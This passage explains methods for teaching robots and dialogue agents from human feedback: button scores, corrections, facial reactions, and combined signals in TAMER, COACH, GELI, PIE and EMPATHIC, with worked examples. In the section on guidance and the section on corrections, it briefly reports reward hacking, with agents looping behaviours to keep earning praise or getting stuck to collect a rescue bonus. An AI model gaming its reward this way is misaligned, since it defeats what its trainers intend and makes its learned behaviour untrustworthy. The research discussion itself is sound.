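The Tetris program that Knox and colleagues had students train uses TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced. The program learns to predict the trainer's scores by supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. In Knox and Stone's version, the prediction is a weighted sum of features of the situation. When the trainer presses a button, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between its prediction and the actual score. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score.

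Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, a TAMER agent doesn't add up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences. For example, an owner who presses "bad" as a robot vacuum turns towards a rug expects it to get tangled. The agent also doesn't update its weights when the trainer gives no feedback, because silence is ambiguous.

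People need time to react, so a score usually refers to something that happened a moment ago. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each score among recent actions. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and it takes a new action every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that people respond between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after an action, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a score arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

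| When the action took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 second window | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | None | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

This rule is reasonable when people watch closely and know they are supposed to respond. It wouldn't help an owner who comes home to find the fringe in knots and presses "bad" an hour after it happened.

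TAMER learned quickly from ordinary people. Knox and Stone's instructions gave Tetris trainers about 10 minutes to practise and 15 for the real training. Nine trainers' agents cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. Programs that learned without a trainer had cleared about five lines or fewer by that stage, though the best of them cleared more than 580,000 after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better, and the agents' skill then levelled off.

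Some of the strongest evidence for deliberate teaching comes from Knox, Stone, Cui and Niekum, who later studied reactions together in EMPATHIC.

### Scores that depend on what the agent usually does

TAMER treats the trainer's scores as examples of a fixed standard. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested whether people use such a standard. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares, and scored each step from −50 to 50. The negative end of the scale represented scolding and a mild electric shock, and the positive end represented praise and treats. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, fairly well or perfectly, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same fairly good route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary.

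People praised or punished the same behaviour depending on what they had come to expect. Those who had been watching a bad dog gave the first step of a fairly good route an average of 9.8. Those who had already seen that route twice gave the step −18.3, and those who had been watching a perfect dog gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such scores resemble an action's advantage over the agent's average choice, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose.

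Suppose the vacuum finds a third route that clips one corner of the rug and returns 6. If the vacuum currently always drives straight across, V is 5, so clipping the corner has an advantage of +1. If it later learns to take the detour every time, V rises to 7.29 and the advantage of clipping the corner falls to −1.29. The owner might reasonably praise the route before this change and complain about it afterward. TAMER would treat the two scores as contradictory measurements of the same quantity.

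The advantage doesn't perfectly match the scores people gave in the dog experiment. When the dog repeated its usual behaviour, its advantage was zero, but people gave it a clearly negative score. They may have been comparing its behaviour with the best route as well as with what it had done before. The experiment is strong evidence that expectations affect scores, but weaker evidence that the scores follow the advantage formula.

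MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, uses each score to change the policy directly. Praise makes recent actions more likely and criticism makes them less likely, in proportion to the score. If the scores equal the advantage, the policy improves until no small change would make it better. Silence leaves the policy unchanged, so the trainer can safely stop praising gradually.

A trainer also used COACH to teach five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, to a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned, for example, to follow a pink ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. With TAMER, the robot learned only the simpler behaviours and kept forgetting them. In one test, the trainer taught it to stay still near the ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. Later, a single press for staying still made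 it drive off, because the smaller total counted as a lower score under TAMER. However, the trainer was one of COACH's inventors and knew which kinds of feedback suited it, so other people would probably need more time.

### Guidance

People also use buttons in ways that designers didn't intend. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, let people control a simulated robot's reward signal. The robot treated each reward as a judgment of what it had just done, but people also used rewards to steer what it would do next. They gave more positive rewards than negative ones, perhaps partly as encouragement, and changed how they taught as they came to understand how the robot learned.

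Treating guidance as evaluation can teach an agent the opposite of what the person meant. Suppose the vacuum is driving over the rug's fringe, and the owner presses "good" to encourage it to carry on towards the hall. A TAMER agent would credit what it was doing 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, which was tangling the rug.

Too much praise can also lead to reward hacking. MacGlashan and colleagues describe earlier research in which agents found loops of behaviour that kept earning positive feedback. For example, a robot vacuum whose owner praises it for approaching its dock could repeatedly back away and approach again.

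Designers can reduce both problems by giving people a separate channel for each kind of message. Thomaz and Breazeal did this in the game Sophie's Kitchen by adding guidance that narrowed the robot's choices. If a robot vacuum has twelve possible actions and only two involve the spilt rice, pointing at the rice rules out the other ten. A separate button for encouragement makes people less likely to use the scoring button to encourage the robot.

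Guidance is an efficient way to direct the next action, but it provides only indirect information about the reward function. An owner who points at the rice probably thinks it matters more than the crumbs, at least for now. The vacuum could apply the noisily rational formula to the owner's choice, treating the places the owner might have pointed as the options. If it only follows the instruction, it will clean up the rice without learning what to do first tomorrow.

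Guidance also requires the person to know what should happen next. Knox and Stone observe that trainers sometimes know an agent has done badly without knowing why, and a score is then easier to give than advice. They also noted in 2009 that advice often had to be written in a programming language. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but they can't supply the reason for the agent's failure when the trainer doesn't know it.

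### Corrections, and how the robot's competence changes them

Much recent research on robots uses *corrections*, in which a person takes over partway through a task and then hands back control. A correction is a short demonstration that the person chooses when to give, and it also implies that something was going wrong. Corrections let the robot do the easy parts alone. In *Zetta-RSR*, one person supervised four robots at a time, and supervising 600 attempts took 6 to 8.5 person-hours, compared with 64 for the 600 initial demonstrations.

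Designers often assume that people correct a robot when, and only when, it is about to make a mistake. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 participants. Each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes and could grab the arm to redirect it. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a fixed plan and everyone received full pay. Without help, a competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of its placements and an incompetent one in 25%.

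Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it late. People did the opposite.

| Measure | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 3% | 11% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 10% | 2% |
| Path remaining when people stepped in (ordinary, efficient motion) | 14% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and step in as soon as it starts to go wrong, but wait to see whether a poor one will recover. On this account, as in the dog experiment, people's expectations of the agent affect how they respond to the same behaviour.

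A robot's competence also affects what it can infer when nobody corrects it. The error rates above imply that about a quarter of the incompetent robot's uncorrected placements were failures, compared with about 1% of the competent robot's. Wang and colleagues report 4% for the incompetent robot and 7% for the competent one, and advise researchers to trust a lack of correction less when the robot is competent. Those shares are hard to reconcile with their other figures, which support the opposite advice.

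The timing of an intervention is also harder to interpret than it looks. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people as they supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. When people took over, the robot's most recent action was generally about as good as its actions at other times. But people tended to step in after the robot's progress had levelled off or fallen, with progress measured as V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ), where V* is the best expected return from a state. Attributing an intervention to the robot's last action will therefore often be a mistake.

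The corrections were worse than demonstrations from the same kind of people. Some also followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion worth exploring and give the robot a bonus for the corrected actions. The robot could then learn to get stuck in order to be rescued and receive the bonus. They prevent this by leaving the bonus out of the robot's estimates of future reward, so that the bonus applies only to the correction. Their method raised success rates by 10–50% over competing methods.

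Supervising a robot is still work, even when the supervisor rarely touches it. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the need for constant vigilance limits how long and how widely people can train robots this way, because supervisors get tired, react slowly and cost money. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to detect when a robot is making no progress and return it to a more promising state. The model reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. A model like this can take over from the supervisor when a peg jams, because everyone agrees that the peg should go in the hole, but whether a tangled fringe is a problem still depends on the owner.

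The following table compares what each method requires and provides, with reactions in the last row.

| Method | Skill | Attention | Timing | Information returned | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performing the task or controlling the robot | Full, for the whole task | Usually before the robot acts alone | Which action the person prefers at each step | The robot takes clumsiness for preference |
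| Critique | Judging behaviour | Full, during the review | After the behaviour | Which parts were good or bad, but not what would be better | The person marks adequate behaviour as ideal |
| Evaluative feedback | Judging behaviour quickly | Continuous | Within about a second | How good recent behaviour was, often relative to what the person expects | The score goes to the wrong action, or the person's standard shifts |
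| Guidance | Knowing a useful next step | At each decision | Before the action | What to do next, and only indirectly why | The robot takes a hint about the future as praise for the past |
| Correction | Controlling the robot briefly | Continuous | Often after progress stalls | That something was going wrong, and one way to continue | The person steps in needlessly, too late or clumsily |
| Reaction | None | Whatever the person happens to pay | Whenever the person reacts | Weak evidence of how good something was | The reaction was about something else |

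## The case for combining reactions with deliberate feedback

Kate Candon started a doctorate hoping that robots could learn from implicit feedback alone. A labmate was working on EMPATHIC, and Candon tried something similar by recording people's faces while they played Space Invaders with a program. Their facial reactions helped predict which behaviour they preferred, but some of the biggest reactions were unrelated to what the program had done. In July 2025 Candon told Robohub that "using implicit feedback only was just so hard", and that the difficulty had led Candon towards combining implicit and explicit feedback.

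Candon didn't rely on deliberate teaching alone because it can take too long. Candon expects people to stop using a robot if they are still telling it after three days that the blankets go on the couch and not the chair.

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of feedback is to multiply their likelihoods. In the rug example, a frown or a demonstrated detour alone raises the probability that the owner cares about the rug from 50% to about 86%. Together they raise it to about 97%. This assumes that the frown and the detour are independent once we know whether the owner cares. An owner with a bad back might wince in pain and also steer round the rug because carpet is hard to push across. The vacuum would then wrongly treat the wince and the detour as two independent pieces of evidence that the owner cares about the rug.

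Metz and colleagues noted in 2024 that few systems combine explicit and implicit feedback. The systems that combine them use implicit feedback for different purposes, such as dividing up a score that a person gave deliberately, adding evidence to button presses, or choosing when to ask a question.

### Dividing one score among many remarks

Most people could say how pleasant a half-hour video call was, but few could rate every remark the other person made. A chatbot learning from such calls needs something closer to a rating of each remark, because it chooses one reply at a time. Working out which event a piece of feedback refers to is called *credit assignment*. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) use the listener's face to help with credit assignment, in a method they call GELI, for "global explicit" and "local implicit".

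GELI trains a small language model to read a conversation so far and predict a reward for the next remark. Training minimises

L = λL_GE + (1 − λ)L_LI.

L_GE is the squared difference between the listener's score for the whole session and the sum of the predicted rewards. L_LI is the average squared difference between each predicted reward and a face score, which is 1 if a classifier detects a positive expression on the listener's face and 0 otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the session score counts relative to the face scores.

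Suppose a speaker makes four remarks and the listener rates the conversation 6 out of 10. If the rewards could be any numbers, the two parts of the formula would produce the following.

| Remark | Listener's face | Session score alone | Faces alone | Both, with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm greeting | Smiles | 1.5 | 1 | 1.94 |
| "Have you finished college?" | Looks away | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
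| A story about a dog | Smiles | 1.5 | 1 | 1.94 |
| "Mhm" | Neutral | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Total | | 6 | 2 | 5.76 |

Any four rewards that add up to 6 fit the session score perfectly, including the equal split in the third column, or 6 for "mhm" and nothing for the rest. Rewards based on faces alone single out two remarks but add up to far less than the listener's score. With both signals, each remark that got a smile earns exactly 1 more than each remark that didn't, and the formula spreads the rest evenly. As λ approaches 1, the rewards approach 2, 1, 2 and 1.

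The real reward model has to predict the numbers from the text, so it has to learn, over many conversations, what kinds of remark tend to go with smiles and high scores. It can therefore also score a remark when no face is visible. Lee and colleagues used it to train Llama-2, a language model from 2023. Llama-2 wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

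The data came from the CANDOR corpus, which contains 1,656 recorded video conversations, averaging 31 minutes each, and a survey that asked participants how positive or negative they had felt overall. To test the trained chatbots, Lee and colleagues had 300 crowd workers read excerpts from conversations and mark which of several replies met each of eight criteria. Three of the criteria are shown here.

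| Source of the reply | Would make the user feel positive | Rater would talk to it again | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, without this training | 27% | 28% | 80% |
| Trained on session scores alone | 16% | 11% | 69% |
| Trained on faces alone | 25% | 26% | 90% |
| Trained on both (GELI) | 44% | 42% | 81% |

These results are good evidence for combining the signals, because Lee and colleagues also tested each one separately. Training on session scores alone made the chatbot worse on all eight criteria. That reward model gave nearly the same reward to every remark, so the chatbot had little to learn from, and some of the chatbot's replies were full of "like" and "totally". Training on faces alone had mixed results. GELI, which combines both signals, scored highest on six of the eight criteria.

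The raters may have favoured a chatty style over good conversation, though. They also rated the actual next reply from the person in the recording, and only 16% of those replies met the first criterion, compared with 27% of Llama-2's. Many of the real replies were short, such as "uh huh" and "okay", which keep a conversation going but look poor when compared with a paragraph of written sympathy.

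### Letting a language model interpret the reactions

GELI's rule for faces gives 0 both to a listener who looks away in discomfort and to one who is calmly waiting for the next sentence. Someone also has to design the rule. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a follow-up to GELI, uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for this instead.

Software measures 17 features of the conversation, including the pitch and loudness of the voice, nods, smiles, whether the person is looking at the screen, and the estimated probabilities of eight facial emotions. It averages each feature over an utterance and describes the result in words. The language model then receives the transcript, these descriptions of the listener's reactions and the session score, with instructions to give each of the speaker's remarks a positive, negative or zero value so that the values add up to the session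 score.

For the four remarks above, it might return 2, −1, 5 and 0. These numbers are invented, but the college question comes from a real CANDOR conversation. With only the transcript, the language model gave the question a neutral or slightly positive reward, presumably because asking about someone's education looks like polite interest. The reward was clearly negative when the model also had the listener's reactions.

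The rest of the method resembles GELI. A small text-only model learns to predict the language model's numbers, and its predictions are the rewards for training Llama-2. The evaluation included a version in which o3-mini saw only the transcript, so readers can see how much the reactions added. The next table gives the share of replies that made raters want to talk to the chatbot again.

| Test conversations | Llama-2 | GELI | Language model, text only | Language model, text and reactions |
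|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDOR (video calls) | 16% | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| SODA (social chat written by a language model) | 5% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| ESConv (emotional support) | 17% | 31% | 31% | 40% |

Adding reactions improved the score on seven of nine criteria in each of the three collections, but most of the gains were small. On CANDOR, the largest gain was under 4 percentage points, and raters thought the text-only version's replies were slightly more likely to make someone feel positive (25% against 23%). GELI, which uses a crude rule about smiles, did about as well as the new method on CANDOR and SODA, so the main advantage of the language model may be that nobody has to write such a rule.

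The results for the reward models are similar. The new method's predicted rewards added up to within about 5 points of the session scores, which run up to 100, compared with about 13 for GELI. That is a surprisingly large improvement for a model whose only input is a transcript, but the reactions contributed almost none of it, since the text-only version did just as well. The reactions did have a small effect on the predicted reward, which was 0.012 higher for remarks that got a positive expression than for other remarks, while the text-only version showed no such difference. The gap was 0.063 for GELI, which trains directly on expressions.

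In the emotional-support conversations, training with reactions more than doubled the share of replies that made raters want to return, but the share that made sense fell from 92% to 77%.

Both studies trained each model only once. The margins of error they report come from differences between batches of test conversations, so a second training run could reorder the closer results. The language model's division of the score may also be unstable. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* warns that small changes in the wording of the instructions can change the rewards a lot, although two runs on the same ten conversations agreed 89% of the time on whether a remark deserved a positive reward, a zero or negative one, or none at all.

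A more basic limit is that everyone in the CANDOR recordings was reacting to another person. People smile at each other partly out of politeness, and they may not do the same with a chatbot. Candon's dissertation cites research in which people gave fewer nonverbal signals to a robot when no other humans were present, and showed fewer physiological signs of emotion with artificial agents than with people. A reward model trained on human conversations can still learn which remarks people like. But recordings of people talking to machines, which a company could collect most easily, might contain much less feedback for the same method to use.

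A chatbot can also use facial expressions without learning from them. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) turned facial action units into phrases such as "slightly knits eyebrows" and added them to the instructions of three language models acting as tutors. In 960 simulated lessons, this made the tutors' replies more responsive to the student's expression without making the explanations less clear. The students were also simulated, using videos of people posing the expressions. The tutor's reward function and policy stay the same throughout, so its adjustments to a student's expressions don't carry over to the next lesson.

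### Learning from what people do and which buttons they press

Candon's own method for combining feedback is PIE, short for "preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback". Its implicit feedback comes from people's actions during a shared task, not from their faces.

Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, developed PIE for a pizza-making task in which a robot fetches ingredients and a person assembles the pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but the robot doesn't know how the person likes to work. For example, some people want the cheese on before the sauce, and some want only one ingredient on the table at a time.

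PIE gives each of them a reward of the form

R(s, a) = R_goal(s, a) + c w·φ(s, a).

R_goal rewards progress on the pizza. The features φ(s, a) describe how action a in state s affects the order of the ingredients and the clutter on the table. The eight weights w, six for ordering and two for clutter, measure how much the person minds each feature, and c sets how much these preferences count compared with progress.

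The person and the robot have different actions, so their goal rewards and features differ, but PIE assumes the weights are the same for both. This lets the robot learn from the person's actions. For example, if someone keeps putting the olives back in storage, they probably dislike clutter, and the robot should stop bringing things early.

PIE assumes that people are noisily rational, as in the demonstration example, but that they consider only the immediate reward of each action. It turns every piece of feedback into a set of accepted actions and a set of rejected ones.

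| Feedback | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The person puts the olives back | Putting the olives back | Everything else the person could have done |
| The person presses "good" | What the robot just did | Everything else the robot could have done |
| The person presses "bad" | Everything else the robot could have done | What the robot just did |

The likelihood of a set of weights is then

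L(w) = ∏ [ Σ_accepted exp(βR(s, a)) / Σ_all exp(βR(s, a)) ],

where the product runs over all the feedback so far, the upper sum covers the accepted actions, and the lower sum covers the accepted and rejected actions together. For the person's own actions, R is the person's reward. For button presses, it is the robot's. The robot starts from many guesses at the weights and adjusts each one to raise the likelihood.

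A small example with invented rewards shows how the two kinds of feedback combine. Suppose β = 1 and the robot thinks the person is equally likely to be tidy or not to mind clutter. The sauce and the olives are both on the table. The person can add the sauce, which has a reward of 1 for either type of person, or put the olives back, which has a reward of 2 for a tidy person and 0 for one who doesn't mind clutter. A tidy person puts the olives back with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 73%, and one who doesn't mind clutter does so with probability 27%. If the person puts the olives back, the probability that they are tidy rises from 50% to 73%.

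The robot fetches the cheese while the sauce is still out, and the person presses "bad". The robot could instead have fetched the mushrooms or waited. For a tidy person, waiting is worth 1 and fetching anything is worth 0. These values are reversed for the other kind of person. The formula gives "bad" a probability of 79% if the person is tidy and 58% if not. By itself, that press would raise the probability that the person is tidy only from 50% to 58%, because the person might have objected to the cheese. Combined with the evidence from the olives, it raises the probability of tidiness to 79%.

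In simulations, combining the two kinds of feedback clearly worked better than using either alone. Candon and colleagues ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each and measured the distance between the estimated and true weights. They then tested PIE with 21 people, who each made a practice pizza and then three more with a robot arm. Each person chose a preference from a list, so the researchers had a right answer to compare with. They ran the learning on the recorded data afterwards, so the robot didn't adapt during the session.

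| Measure (lower is better) | Buttons only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weights, simulation | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Error in the weights, 21 people | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Share of robot actions that go against the preference, 21 people | 47% | 33% | 36% |

The results with real people are much less convincing. The differences in error between the three methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. The robot did the wrong thing slightly less often with the actions alone than with the actions and buttons together, and this is the measure a person making pizza would notice. The study gives some reason to add people's actions to their button presses, but little reason to do the reverse.

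The simulated people were also unusually easy to learn from. They pressed a button after every robot action, never pressed the wrong one, and chose their actions using the same formula the robot used to interpret them. The robot's estimates got worse when it assumed the wrong β for the person's actions. With real people, the researchers had to estimate β from a single practice pizza.

The assumption of shared weights is a bigger problem for using PIE at home, because people often want help with the tasks they avoid. Candon told Robohub that a person who loves to cook might want the robot only to do the dishes. That person would cook and leave the dishes in the sink, and a robot that based its priorities on this behavior might infer that clean dishes don't matter.

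Candon planned in 2025 to extend the method to faces and gestures, but the version published in 2026 still uses only actions and buttons. Faces would be harder to include. When someone puts the olives back, the robot can list what else they could have done, but nobody has a list of the faces a person could have made instead of a frown, or of what each would have meant. One option is to use a reaction mapping to convert reactions into estimated "good" and "bad" button presses, and to give these a lower β than real presses.

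Candon and others have released two datasets, called REACT, that could be used to try this. They contain more than 1,000 minutes of people reacting to robots and pressing feedback buttons in a game and a photography session. It is harder to decide what a robot should do when the signals conflict. PIE treats all its feedback alike, and Candon's dissertation leaves open how a robot should weigh one kind against another. The dissertation gives the example of a robot that hands Alice a pizza topping. Alice smiles, Bob presses "bad job", and Alice then looks sad. A robot that uses only the button press learns that the topping was a mistake, but one that also uses Alice's face has to work out whether she is sad about the topping or about Bob.

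### Using a reaction as a cue to ask

A robot that can't tell what a frown means could ask the person, as Candon proposed in 2023. An important advantage over the other combinations is that misreading a frown only wastes a few seconds of the person's time on an unnecessary question, instead of teaching the robot something false.

Candon suggests two ways to detect a good moment to ask for feedback. A model could predict when someone is about to press a "good" or "bad" button, or it could look for any unusual change in their behaviour, without deciding whether the change is positive or negative. The robot could then ask whether its last action was wrong, what it should have done instead, or why the action was wrong. Asking why could be the most useful for a robot vacuum. The answer "it's my grandmother's rug" would give it more information than repeated frowns, provided it can use the answer.

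However, a vacuum that asks only after a frown would miss many owners who care about the rug. With the earlier frown rates of 60% for these owners and 10% for those who don't care, it would ask after about 35% of tangles if both kinds of owner are equally common, but it would not ask the 40% of caring owners who don't frown. Candon therefore also suggests asking when the robot has tried several things and the person's reactions haven't changed or still seem negative.

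In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that works much like this. Its software estimates facial action units from video and classifies whether each moment is a possible response to an error. The arm pauses if more than half of the last four seconds look like a response and the arm is moving or stopped moving less than three seconds ago. It then asks a yes-or-no question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" An ambiguous remark can also trigger the question. If the person answers that nothing is wrong, the system raises its threshold for a while so that it doesn't keep questioning someone who frowns in concentration.

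The experiment compared this arm with one that responded only when people reported an error. Fourteen people used each version to build a bench from pipes and to pack objects into boxes. The arm made planned mistakes, such as picking up the wrong pipe or putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. The version that watched for reactions detected errors sooner, and people rated it a better teammate. It also worked on the packing task, although its facial classifier had learned only from reactions during an assembly task.

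This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of reactions. The system asked questions in only one condition, so people may simply have liked being asked. A third condition with the same number of questions, asked at random moments, would have shown how much the facial reactions contributed. The study also tested error detection, not preference learning. After detecting a mistake, the system apologised and carried out a preprogrammed recovery. It didn't update a reward function, so it could repeat the same mistake.

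Timing may be more difficult outside the laboratory. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) analyses people's reactions to robot errors in the wild. People reacted to 98% of the errors, but they took 19 seconds on average, and the delay varied widely. If a robot makes a mistake and stops, a three-second limit would discard many of those reactions. If it keeps moving, the reaction would fall within the limit but could come several actions after the mistake, and the robot might ask about the wrong action.

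The same recordings suggest that a robot sometimes doesn't need to ask questions. Reactions typically began with implicit signals and moved on to explicit ones, and for 58% of the errors people volunteered information beyond the fact that something was wrong. A robot that waited a little after the first grimace might get a better explanation than it would by asking, but it would lose some of the speed that Stiber and colleagues gained by asking early.

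The 98% figure is also not the share of reactions that are about errors. Suppose a vacuum makes one mistake an hour and its owner always frowns at the mistake, but also frowns at a laptop five times an hour. If the vacuum asked a question after every frown, five out of six questions would interrupt the owner for no reason. Raising the threshold after each false alarm would reduce the interruptions, but also make the vacuum more likely to miss the frown about the rug.

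## How much reactions reveal about reward: the EMPATHIC experiments

Adding reactions to other feedback is worthwhile only if people's faces reveal something about what they want. Cui and colleagues tested this by filming 17 people as they watched a program win and lose money on their behalf. The researchers knew the reward function, so they could check how much of it a person or a neural network could recover from the faces.

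### The taxi and the sorting robot

In the main task, Robotaxi, a yellow bus drives around an 8 × 8 grid. At each step it goes straight, turns left or turns right. It earns $6 for picking up a passenger, loses $1 for hitting a roadblock and loses $5 for hitting a parked car. The grid holds up to two of each, and anything the bus hits disappears and soon reappears elsewhere. An episode lasts 200 steps.

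The bus chose one of the three kinds of object at random, drove towards it, and chose again once it had hit something. At every step it also had a 10% chance of choosing again early. Cui and colleagues hoped that these sudden changes of target would provoke reactions. The three rewards add up to zero, so a bus that hits each kind of object equally often earns nothing overall.

Participants first practised driving the bus. They then received $12 in poker chips and spent $4 per episode to lease a bus for three episodes. After each episode the researchers added or removed chips according to the bus's score, and at the end participants exchanged their chips for a gift card. They could choose which vehicle to lease, but the choice affected only its appearance. Cui and colleagues included the choice and the chips to make people care more about the outcome and react more.

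The researchers told participants only that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes" and did not ask them to teach. The participants' reactions are therefore much closer to the owner's frown at a robot vacuum than deliberate expressions would be.

The setting was less realistic. Participants sat in an isolated room with nothing to do except watch the bus, while few people would watch a robot vacuum that closely. Most were computer science students, with an average age of 20, and 14 of the 17 had studied AI or worked in it.

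Fourteen of the participants also watched a robot arm sort objects on a table. They earned $2 when the arm put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. Each person saw seven short episodes, drawn from eight preprogrammed movements.

### What six researchers could tell from the faces

Before training a network, the six researchers tried to infer the rewards themselves. Each watched one shortened episode from each of the 17 participants, with the participant's face next to the game. Coloured blocks hid what the objects were, and the researcher had to work out which colour was worth +6, which −1 and which −5. The bus chose its targets at random, so its route revealed little about these values.

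Three objects make three pairs, so each researcher ordered 51 pairs across the 17 participants. The number of correctly ordered pairs follows from the average Kendall's tau. The p-value is the probability that random guessing would produce a result at least this extreme.

| Researcher | Pairs in the right order, out of 51 | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.569 | 0.004 |
| B | 33 | 0.294 | 0.059 |
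| C | 32 | 0.255 | 0.123 |
| D | 31 | 0.216 | 0.185 |
| E | 28 | 0.098 | 0.319 |
| F | 21 | −0.176 | 0.179 |
| Average | 31 | 0.209 | 0.078 |

With six people taking the test, one might do well by luck. Cui and colleagues therefore lowered the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008, and only researcher A's result met it.

One success is fairly good evidence that the faces contained information about the rewards, since researcher A had little other information. But the average researcher put only 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had also designed the experiment and knew that the three colours stood for one gain, one small loss and one large loss. A vacuum learning whether its owner minds a tangled fringe would not know the possible rewards in advance.

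The exercise helped the researchers design the network. They noticed seven gestures that had influenced their guesses: smiling, pouting, raising the eyebrows, frowning, nodding, shaking the head and rolling the eyes. Two of the researchers then watched the videos without seeing the game and marked when each gesture started and stopped, and whether it looked positive, negative or neutral.

### From a face to three probabilities

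The reaction mapping takes a few seconds of video and estimates the probability that the bus has just earned +6, −1 or −5. OpenFace 2.0 first extracts 35 measurements of facial action units from each frame, at 30 frames per second.

OpenFace also tracks the position and angle of the head. The system subtracts a running average from these, so it doesn't matter if someone sits slightly to the left. It then uses a Fourier transform to break the movement down into regular oscillations of different speeds. This distinguishes a nod, which is a repeated up-and-down movement at a particular speed, from slowly leaning forward.

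To keep the input small, the system combines groups of consecutive frames and keeps the highest value of each measurement. This preserves brief movements, such as an eyebrow raised for a few frames, that an average might hide. The network receives 13 of these combined frames. Cui and colleagues tried windows that began before the event, in case people reacted in anticipation, but the one they chose through their search began at the event.

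The network has roughly 100,000 adjustable weights. Training chooses them to minimise a loss with three parts:

L = L_reward + λ₁L_sign + λ₂L_gesture.

L_reward is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the reward that occurred. L_sign is the same calculation applied only to whether the reward was positive or negative. L_gesture is the distance between the gestures the network detects and those the two researchers marked. The search for the best settings gave λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1.

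L_sign is included because L_reward penalizes all mistakes alike. Suppose the bus hits a roadblock, for which the correct reward is −1. One network gives the rewards +6, −1 and −5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, while another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Both give the correct reward a probability of 0.3, so L_reward is 1.20 for both. But the first network gives a 90% probability to a negative reward, and the second only 40%. If the sign prediction is the sum of the probabilities of the two negative rewards, L_sign is 0.11 for the first network and 0.92 for the second. With L_sign weighted by 2 and gestures left out, the total loss is 1.41 for the first and 3.04 for the second, so training penalizes mistaking a negative reward for a positive one much more than mistaking a small negative reward for a large one.

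L_gesture helps because 17 people provide very little data for a network of this size. The network could easily learn a coincidence, such as one participant tilting their head before three good events. Training it to recognise frowns and nods as well makes it less likely to rely on such coincidences. Cui and colleagues also tried training a network directly on the video, without OpenFace, but it did no better than predicting how common each reward was. They suspected that this was due to too little data and too little tuning.

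The network trains only on moments when the bus hit something. This makes the problem much simpler, because the collision is already known and the agent only has to infer from the person's face how they felt about it. A vacuum could use the same approach for tangles and bumps that its sensors detect, but not for annoyances they can't detect, such as its noise.

### Inferring a ranking

A single facial reaction is weak evidence, so the agent combines the mapping's outputs over an episode. The agent is told that the three kinds of object are worth +6, −1 and −5, but not which kind has which value. It starts by treating the six possible rankings as equally likely.

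Suppose the bus hits object A, and the mapping gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the values +6, −1 and −5. The bus then hits object B, and the mapping gives the same values probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. For each ranking, the agent multiplies the probability of A's value under that ranking by the probability of B's value. The six products add up to 0.70, so dividing each by 0.70 gives the probability of each ranking.

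| A | B | C | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.29 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.29 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.09 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.17 |
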